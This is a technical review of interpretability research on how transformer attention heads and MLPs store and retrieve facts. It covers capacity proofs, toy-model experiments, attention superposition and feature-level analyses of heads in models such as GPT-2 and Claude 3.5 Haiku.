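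The proof's size requirements for S subjects, R relations and at most D different answers per relation are as follows, leaving out constants and log factors:

| Requirement | Attention only | Attention and MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Total head dimension, H · d_h | S + R | S + R |
| Length of the vectors, d | The larger of R and D | No more than log factors |
| MLP width, m | None | Number of facts that share the commonest answer |
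| MLP width times vector length, m · d | None | S · R |

In both cases, the total head dimension has to grow with S + R because attention must distinguish every subject and relation from noise. The facts themselves can be stored in either attention or the MLP, and the paper concludes that one layer recalls them all if the parameters of either part grow in line with the number of facts.

For attention alone, the H · d_h · d required to store a million facts depends on the shape of the database. With 1,000 subjects, 1,000 relations and 8 possible answers per relation, it is about 2 million. With 100,000 subjects, 10 relations and 10,000 possible answers per relation, it is about a billion, because the vectors need about 10,000 numbers each. A database of people and their birthplaces is more like the second case. The MLP construction avoids this increase because it never has to add up all the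 answers of a relation. These figures apply to one attention-only construction, and a better one may exist.

Nichani and colleagues used databases with as many relations as subjects and 8 answers per relation, which suits attention. They trained models with different proportions of attention and MLP weights, and searched for the largest database each could learn with 99% accuracy. Across many proportions, the number of facts grew linearly with the total number of parameters. On a fixed database of 32 subjects and 32 relations, they could replace MLP weights with attention weights and keep accuracy near 100%, as long as the model had enough attention weights to find the subject and relation.

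They also tracked how a simplified layer with linear attention learns. If there are many more subjects than relations, the layer first learns to predict from the relation alone. For the capital of France, for example, it gives all capitals similar probabilities. It starts to use the subject only later. One likely reason is that each relation appears more often than each subject, four times as often with 16 subjects and 4 relations.

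In an experiment of that size, with 8 answers per relation, the loss began at ln 32, or about 3.5, the loss from guessing among all 32 answers. It then stayed near ln 8, or about 2.1, for a while before falling to zero. The theorem requires at least 128 subjects for this many relations and answers, so the effect evidently doesn't depend on the theorem's exact conditions. A softmax head with random embeddings also went through a stage in which it had learned the relations but not the subjects.

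### Switching the parts of a layer on and off

The theory shows that attention and an MLP can replace each other on a suitable task, but not which one stores the facts after ordinary training. Experiments from 2026 tested this on a task much like the 50-token table. Each prompt consisted of two tokens and had a randomly assigned label. The vocabulary had 32 tokens, so there were at most 32² = 1,024 facts to learn.

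The full model had one attention head as wide as its vectors, an MLP, a bypass around each, and normalization steps that rescale the vectors. The researchers could turn off the normalization, the MLP, its bias terms, or the bypass around it. They could also change the function inside the MLP from ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, to GELU, which is smoother. They replaced attention rather than removing it, because the first token's information has to reach the second position. The replacement was either uniform attention, which always gives each token half the weight, or a plain sum of two embeddings, each from its position's own table.

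For every combination, the researchers ran four binary searches for the largest number of facts the model could learn without error. At each search step, they trained 11 copies from different random starting points, for up to 50,000 passes through the facts at the first learning rate. Copies that reached 95% accuracy but not 100% got more training at lower rates. In the main results, a search step counts as a success if any of the 11 copies learned every fact.

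| Change to the model | Additional facts learned | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the MLP | 324 to 794 | 60% to 373% |
| Adding normalization, without an MLP | 162 to 362 | 79% to 174% |
| Adding normalization, with an MLP | 22 to 240 | 2% to 42% |
| Uniform instead of learned attention | 46 to 222 | 8% to 39% |
| Sum of embeddings instead of uniform attention | 74 to 176 | 8% to 24% |
| Adding the bypass around the MLP | −8 to 244 | −1% to 34% |
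| Adding bias terms | −52 to 156 | −5% to 22% |
| GELU instead of ReLU | −6 to 78 | 0% to 13% |

The ranges cover the different settings of the other parts. Some models learned all 1,024 facts, so some changes may help more than the table shows.

The MLP made by far the biggest difference. Without an MLP or normalization, the models learned only about 208 facts, whether they used learned attention, uniform attention or a sum. In every other setting, learned attention did worst and the sum did best. The researchers conclude that attention probably does little here except add the two tokens' information.

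Learned attention can do everything uniform attention can, since a head whose scores are all zero is uniform. Its lower results must therefore come from training, and they also varied much more between repeated runs. The researchers stress that their counts measure what models learn in training, not what they could represent.

The difference can be large. For example, models with a ReLU MLP and normalization, but no bypass and no bias terms, did almost as badly as models without an MLP. In a later rerun with summed embeddings, this combination stored 504 facts, and 832 after the normalization was removed. But normalization only multiplies each vector by a positive number. Without bias terms in the model, this rescales all the logits equally, so the top answer stays the same. The two models can therefore store exactly the same facts. As a check in the rerun, weights that stored 672 facts without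 normalization were copied into the model with it, and all 672 answers remained right.

Part of the problem seems to be that a fact can stop providing a gradient for changing the hidden units. This happens when all the hidden units are negative for a prompt, because ReLU then sets them all to zero. Adding a bias after the ReLU raised the count from 504 to the maximum of 1,024. This can't be the whole explanation, since removing the normalization also helps, and units stuck at zero should be a problem with or without it.

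### What the MLP contributes

Adding two embeddings gives each label a score from the first token plus a score from the second. This is why Wong's head with equal attention couldn't store Astrid's and Bernard's facts once they were the reverse of each other. A ReLU removes this limitation by responding to combinations of tokens.

Boris the Brave, in *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, gives a small example. The model receives two tokens, each with three possible values, and must return a bit from a table with the rows (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). No sum of two scores can do this, because the second and third rows want opposite things in the first two columns. Two hidden units are enough. One adds 1 if the first token is 1 or 3 and another 1 if the second token is 1 or 3, then subtracts 1, so after the ReLU it is active only when both conditions hold. The other is active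 when the first token is 1 or 2 and the second is 2. Adding the two units gives the table:

| First token | First unit | Second unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |

Each unit contributes a simple pattern that covers several entries, much as a low-rank matrix does. The patterns are messier in trained models because units can have any value and the model can subtract them as well as add them.

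An MLP with one more hidden unit than there are tokens can act as a look-up table. Researchers described in 2026 how to set its weights by hand. Each possible first token gets its own unit, and a large negative weight switches off the units for all the other first tokens. The second token then sets the remaining first-token unit to the number of the correct label. The extra unit is always on and supplies the thresholds that turn this number into a choice of label, much as −j² does in the method for looking up a position by its number. Each fact is stored in one weight and doesn't affect any other fact. The researchers doubt that training would find this solution, and it doesn't work in the models they tested because those have fewer hidden units than tokens.

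In another hand-written construction, facts share hidden units. Each label is assigned several units, and the weights are set so that all of them are off when that label is correct. Wrong labels usually have at least one active unit, so the model picks the label whose units are all off. With 90% accuracy required, this construction stored about 9.7 times fewer facts than a trained model of the same size, though the number of facts grew with size at nearly the same rate. Keeping the hand-written embeddings and training only the output weights reduced the gap to about 3.5 times. Trained models seem to do the reverse and mark the correct label with active units.

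*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) also constructs fact-storing MLPs without training. Its method chooses some of the weights at random, which turns the remaining problem into a system of linear equations, like the one in Dana and colleagues' proof for attention. In preliminary tests on the two-token task, an adapted version of the method beat both the hand-written and the half-trained models but did much worse than fully trained ones. One of the experimenters later reported that AI agents had found hand-coded solutions that seem to match trained models, but these had not yet been verified.

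### Why the verdicts on attention differ

In Dana and colleagues' experiments on nearly the same task, attention-only models beat MLP models, apparently because the MLP was harder to train. The 2026 results fit that explanation, since those experiments trained models for much longer and used the best of 11 runs instead of an average of five.

Dana and colleagues also gave their models many attention heads, while the later models had only one. With a two-token prompt, a single head can treat a combination of tokens differently from the sum of its parts only through its share of attention on the first token. Twenty heads have twenty such shares for each prompt. So the 2026 experiments show that one trained head can do little more than a sum, but they don't test the attention-only models that did well in the earlier work.

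The models with an MLP also had more parameters than those without one, but this doesn't seem to explain the MLP's advantage. In the models that use a sum of embeddings and have no normalization or bypass, the MLP's input matrix comes directly after the embeddings and its output matrix directly before the unembedding, so each pair can be multiplied into a single matrix. If there are as many hidden units as numbers in a vector, the model with an MLP then has exactly as many weights as the model without one, and the only difference is the ReLU. In the rerun, this kind of model learned 832 facts, compared with 208 for the plain sum.

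The task of Nichani and colleagues suits attention better than the two-token task does. Its prompts contain noise, so a head has to select the relevant tokens, which a sum of all the embeddings can't do. Each relation also has its own set of answers, so adding the contributions of the subject and relation is enough to single out the right one. In the two-token task there is nothing to select, and the same labels occur with every token, so addition soon fails.

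### Bits per parameter

One can compare these results with a table by dividing the bits in the memorized answers by the number of parameters. Nichani and colleagues prove that, if the embeddings are fixed in advance, storing N random facts, each with M possible answers, takes at least N log₂ M bits, the size of the plain table. A model with fewer bits can at best store the most frequent facts. If the frequency of the xth most common fact is proportional to 1/x², the lowest possible loss is inversely proportional to the number of bits.

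Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) made an early measurement by training language models of different sizes on made-up facts. According to Nichani and colleagues' summary, the amount stored grew almost linearly with the number of parameters. Boris the Brave measured the rate in a bare MLP that received the sum of two token vectors and had to return one random bit for each pair. With random embeddings and about as many hidden units as embedding dimensions, the model could learn the whole table with half as many parameters as entries, or about 2 bits per parameter. The best construction Boris the Brave found by hand stored 1.58 bits per parameter, so part of what training does remains unexplained.

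The 2026 models fall in the same range. The rerun used vectors of length 16. If the models also had 16 hidden units and 16 labels, each fact is worth 4 bits, and the model without normalization has 1,280 weights after one combines the adjacent matrices:

| Model | Facts | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-only, 20 heads, guaranteed by Dana and colleagues | 210 | 0.13 |
| Sum of two embeddings, no MLP | 208 | 0.65 |
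| The same with a ReLU | 832 | 2.6 |
| MLP of Boris the Brave | One bit each | About 2 |

Counting the MLP's matrices separately changes the 2.6 to 1.9. The first row is a guarantee rather than a measurement, and Dana and colleagues' attention-only models stored more than that. The 20-head model would have needed to store 1.56 bits per parameter to hold all 2,500 facts, which is less than the small MLPs achieved.

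We can't tell from a high rate where in the model the facts are. Of the 1,280 weights in the small ReLU model, 1,024 are in the embeddings, which are trained along with the rest. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe a version of their model with an MLP, in which the subject embeddings still hold all the facts and the MLP only selects the answer that fits the relation. Removing that MLP would make recall fail, even though the MLP contains none of the answers.

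## What heads in trained language models show

The tasks described so far had a known list of facts or relations, so it was clear what a head had to store. Nobody has such a list for a model trained on ordinary text. To compare one of its heads with a table, researchers first have to find out what the head does, and whether it does one thing or several.

### One head, one rule?

The best evidence for a head with a single function comes from GPT-2 Small. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a late head that lowers the probability of certain tokens. If earlier layers predict a token that occurs in the prompt, the head attends to that token and suppresses it, which corrects the model's tendency to copy too readily. This rule explains 76.9% of the head's impact.

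A look-up table for this job would have a row for every token in the vocabulary, but one short rule generates all the rows. A head with dimension 64 can only approximate that table.

Other heads do several unrelated things. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. One of them, known from earlier work, helps the model track line width by attending from one line break to a previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from the end of a year to its first digit, since the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776". The queries, keys and outputs for these three jobs form separate clusters. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although the model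 splits every year up to 1999 the same way. Neither the attention patterns nor an analysis of individual examples had revealed that limit.

A single head has the capacity for three jobs because it can write in as many independent directions as its head dimension allows, so later layers can distinguish the results. Luger and colleagues contrast this with a single MLP unit, which writes in only one direction. If such a unit has two meanings, other units have to indicate which one applies.

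### Five patterns in two heads

Attention superposition is the stronger claim that a layer holds more reading-and-writing patterns than it has heads, and spreads each pattern over several heads. If so, looking at one head at a time would show fragments of several tables mixed together.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model with two attention heads that was trained to reproduce the output of five heads followed by a ReLU. Each of the five had its own random value-output weights V_i and, for each example, a random set of attention weights A_i. Both kinds of weights were sparse, meaning mostly zeros. The model received the five sets of attention weights and learned how to mix them into two, and it mixed the value-output weights with the same coefficients.

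If m_i is the pair of coefficients for pattern i, and X contains the vectors at all positions, the two heads together produce

Σ_i Σ_j (m_i · m_j) A_i X V_j

The useful terms are those with i = j. Each of the others reads where pattern i reads but writes what pattern j writes. These other terms would vanish only if the five coefficient pairs were all at right angles to each other, but a plane can hold at most two such directions. If the five pairs lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, each useful term has a strength of 1, but every pattern also interferes with two others at a strength of 0.31 and with the remaining two at −0.81.

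When the researchers plotted the learned coefficients, they saw a geometry much like the one in earlier work on networks that store more features than they have dimensions. The model tended not to show superposition when its value-output weights were dense. The formula suggests that this is because a sparse V_j writes to few places, so it does less damage when it reads from the wrong position.

But the toy model leaves out the part of attention that is hardest to share. It is given the attention weights and can mix them with negative coefficients, whereas a real head has to compute its weights from queries and keys, and softmax makes them positive. The toy model therefore shows that sharing heads would help if attention patterns could be mixed freely, but it does not show whether real heads can be shared this way.

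### Did the earlier toy task need superposition?

An earlier toy task led to a dispute about what counts as superposition. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) trained one-layer models on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. The skip-trigrams shared their first token, for example "0 ... 1, then 4" and "0 ... 2, then 5". The information a head reads from the 0 doesn't show whether the current token is 1 or 2, which is the same problem that produces "keep ... in bay". The researchers called such patterns OV-incoherent. When there were more of these patterns than heads, the trained models spread each one over at least two heads, and the researchers interpreted this as superposition.

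Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explained how two heads can handle a large number of these patterns without error. The first head always reads the current token and promotes the token that would complete the pattern. The second head reads the 0 if there is one and writes nothing. If there is no 0, it reads the current token and cancels the first head. With an effect of 5 logits for illustration:

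| Prompt | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ... 1 | +5 for token 4 | Nothing | +5 for token 4 |
| 0 ... 2 | +5 for token 5 | Nothing | +5 for token 5 |
| 3 ... 1 | +5 for token 4 | −5 for token 4 | 0 |

One critic concluded that the task had never needed superposition, because a copying head and a negative copying head solve it exactly, with no interference. In the strict sense, superposition means that a model has more things to represent than dimensions, so they overlap and interfere. In the critic's view, the researchers counted skip-trigrams, assumed that each one needed its own head, and mistook an unfamiliar division of work between heads for superposition.

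The argument seems right to me, and it can be extended. In a model with a direct path from embedding to unembedding, the bigram table can replace the first head, so one head is enough. Anthropic also backed away from the original label, at least in its strict sense, but added that trained models don't separate the two roles so cleanly. These models divide the skip-trigrams between their heads.

In a follow-up experiment, researchers tried to produce superposition in another way, with a task they called OV-coherent. The current token is always the same, and the answer depends on which two of four signal tokens came earlier. There are ten possible pairs, counting repeats. Two heads learned to rank the signal tokens in nearly opposite orders. The researchers argued that such a task pushes a model towards sharing the work between heads, because what a head should write after reading one signal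 token depends on the other. But they noted that a single head with a large enough dimension can also solve the task.

The same critic worked out how one head can do this. It attends equally to both signal tokens, and each token adds 2 to the score of every pair that contains it, or 3 if the pair is that token twice. For a prompt with signal tokens 3 and 4, the correct pair scores 2 + 2 = 4, the pairs "3, 3" and "4, 4" score 3, and no other pair scores more than 2. If token 3 occurs twice, "3, 3" scores 6 and the next best pairs score 4. Equal attention halves all these scores, which doesn't change which pair scores highest. The head needs a dimension of at least 4 to distinguish the four tokens.

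One of the designers had found the same solution on paper, and came to agree that spreading a computation over several heads isn't enough for superposition. But two heads of dimension 1, which are too small to hold the one-head table, also learned the task perfectly. Even with larger heads, the trained models tended to use the opposite rankings rather than the simpler method.

### Anthropic's six questions about real attention layers

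So a pattern spread over several heads doesn't prove that a layer has run out of heads, and the same doubt applies to evidence from real language models. That evidence relies on features, which are directions in the running vector that represent something recognizable, such as "this token is a place name". A sparse autoencoder, a kind of network, learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each vector as a sum of a few of them.

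In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, split the problem into six questions:

- Do the heads in one layer share patterns?
- Do the rule for where to read and the rule for what to write belong together?
- In how many dimensions does a pattern write?
- In how many dimensions does it match queries with keys?
- Do patterns extend over several layers?
- How does a head come to attend where it does?

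They asked readers to treat the answers as preliminary results from a lab meeting.

They first tried training a very wide attention layer, with many simple heads, to imitate an ordinary one. Some of the wide layer's heads implemented single skip-trigrams, and others performed induction, finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. But the results were messy, and the layer was hard to train.

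A second method, the multitoken transcoder, worked better. It finds features at the position being read, moves them with the original heads' attention weights, and writes the result at the destination. Each feature has its own fixed mixture of heads. The researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model and compared them with a version that limited each feature to a single head. At the same error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often attended between seemingly unrelated tokens.

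Jermyn and colleagues call this a moderate reason to believe in attention superposition. That assessment seems right, because a version with less freedom should do somewhat worse even without superposition. The transcoder also mixes attention weights linearly, as the toy model did.

Jermyn and colleagues tested whether the rules for where to read and what to write are independent by comparing features learned jointly with their movement against features learned from the vectors alone. If the rules were independent, both methods should do about equally well. In one comparison, the joint features looked somewhat cleaner. In another, the features learned from the vectors alone were much harder to interpret, and their numerical results were comparable or worse except when very few features were active. They conclude that the two rules are probably coupled and that researchers should study them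 together.

A head's output is only loosely tied to what determines its attention, though, so knowing what a head writes doesn't tell us when it attends. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes heads in GPT-2 small as weighted rules about pairs of features, and cautions that the features with the largest effect on a head's output aren't necessarily the ones that determine its attention.

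Jermyn and colleagues grouped features that used the same mixture of heads and found a smooth range of group sizes. One might expect only two groups based on the number of dimensions a pattern writes in, with skip-trigrams writing in one and copying patterns in many. They also found evidence of sharing between layers, since a sparse autoencoder trained on the values of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate ones.

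The researchers made the least progress on the last question, which was how a head chooses where to read. They tried to rebuild a head's attention from pairs, each matching one query feature with one key feature. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the attention they could reproduce, and adding more didn't reduce the error. They suspect that no reasonable number of such pairs can reproduce that choice.

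### Thousands of small heads

He, Wang and colleagues (2025) got similar results in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* by training substitutes for the attention layers of Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 12 heads per layer. Each substitute has about 6,000 small heads that each write in only one direction, and at most 64 are active at any token. In their tests, the substitutes left about 11% of the variation in the original output unexplained.

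For each small head, He and colleagues counted how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of its output. About half of the small heads needed only one, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more.

The small heads can work with a single number as their value, but not with short queries and keys. Reducing the query-key dimension below the original 64 made the results much worse. Wong's heads, which had only two tokens to choose from, gained more from longer values.

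In Llama 3.1 8B, the method also showed how heads can divide a single look-up. Given "36+62=", the model has to bring both numbers to the last position. Three small heads fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. A plain table would return the number from one row, whereas each head here returns a partial description, and the three together identify the number.

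This evidence does not settle whether real models use superposition. In 2026, the Anthropic group wrote that it still had no confirmed example in a real language model. Luger and colleagues would accept as evidence a behaviour that is hard to interpret from any one head but clear when several are viewed together. They also doubt that existing toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture what real heads do.

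### Why a head attends where it does

Features offer a way to take the query-key table apart, even in deep layers where a position no longer represents just one token. Suppose the vector at the query position is a sum of features f_i with strengths a_i, and the vector at the key position is a sum of features g_j with strengths b_j. Leaving out scaling, bias terms and whatever the features fail to explain, the attention score is

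Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W_QᵀW_K g_j)

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that the part in brackets depends only on the weights. It is a fixed table with a row and a column for each feature, and the prompt determines which cells count. HeadVis uses a dictionary of 10 million features, so this table has 10¹⁴ cells, but its rank can't exceed the head dimension.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The relevant heads match a query that expects a name with keys that contain one, and they give extra weight to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of these heads (roughly 3% to 10% of all heads), the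 model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

They had to change so many heads partly because later heads seem to make up for the ones that stop attending. When they froze the attention of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. So a head may have played a part even if removing it alone changes nothing.

Some heads do more than copy information from the tokens they attend to. Kamath and colleagues studied a model that answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. They found that one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and another set does so if they clash. The first set outputs a signal that the statement is plausible, and the second a signal that something is wrong. The researchers had expected the model to retrieve the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the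 question, but found no clear evidence of that. A look-up table would return what it stores under "banana", whereas here the answer depends on which heads attend. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from yes to no.

Luger and colleagues found a head that seems to attend to the item that doesn't belong. They wrote 185 sentences, each saying that five cities were in one country, though one was not. In 98% of cases, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city, compared with 20% by chance. In the running vectors, a country resembles its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. The query and key weights roughly reverse this, giving a similarity of −0.47 for the country's own cities and near zero for foreign ones.

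*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, by Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), looks for shared directions of this kind without a dictionary of features. It finds low-dimensional parts of the query-key space that correspond to categories of meaning, and others that encode which items in a prompt belong together.

All these methods explain individual scores, but not how softmax weights the scores relative to one another. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter for this relative weighting.

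### Much attention, little information

A head multiplies each attention weight by the vector that the value-output weights produce for that position, so the attention weight alone doesn't determine the position's effect. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a comma and 0.1 on "Paris". If the vectors are (0.2, 0) for the comma and (0, 5) for "Paris", the contributions are (0.18, 0) and (0, 0.5). "Paris" gets a ninth as much attention as the comma, but its contribution is almost three times as large.

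The comma's contribution can also be large and still not matter. If the head writes (3, 0) for it, the contribution is (2.7, 0), which is more than five times as long as the contribution of "Paris". But if later layers use only the second number, they receive nothing from the comma. And if the head adds the same (2.7, 0) in every prompt, the addition carries zero bits of information about the text.

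Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured attention and vector length in BERT's heads on 992 Wikipedia passages. The heads give a great deal of attention to a separator token that marks the end of each passage, but the vectors they write for it tend to be short where the attention is high. The rank correlation between attention and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, compared with −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The separator apparently serves as a default position. This fits an earlier experiment cited in the paper, in which changing the attention on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions.

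Common words also contribute less than rare ones, and again the difference comes from the values. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of the vector that heads write for it, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. Length is still an imperfect measure of information because it doesn't show whether later layers use what a head writes, which requires an intervention to test.

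The June 2026 blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* describes a model trained to return the bit stored at a given address in the prompt, which is a look-up in a context table. Flipping the bit at that address changed the output about 99.5% of the time, and flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time. The attention weights showed the look-up clearly when the memory was small. With a larger memory, the final query's attention was barely concentrated on the right position for most addresses, yet the model still gave the right answers.

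To find the missing route, the author ran the model with and without the flipped bit and copied vectors from one run into the other, one layer and position at a time. This traced the bit from its address to the output over several layers. The evidence comes from one author's work on a single toy model, and two of the author's explanations for how the heads divide the work turned out to be wrong.

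Even when a large attention weight matters, the information the head reads may not be about the token that receives the weight. Luger and colleagues found that in a text about a trip to Zambia, the head that detects what doesn't belong put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on an unrelated "a". An earlier head had read the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at that position. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention on "a" fell to 0.08. With the other African countries in its place, the median was 0.27.
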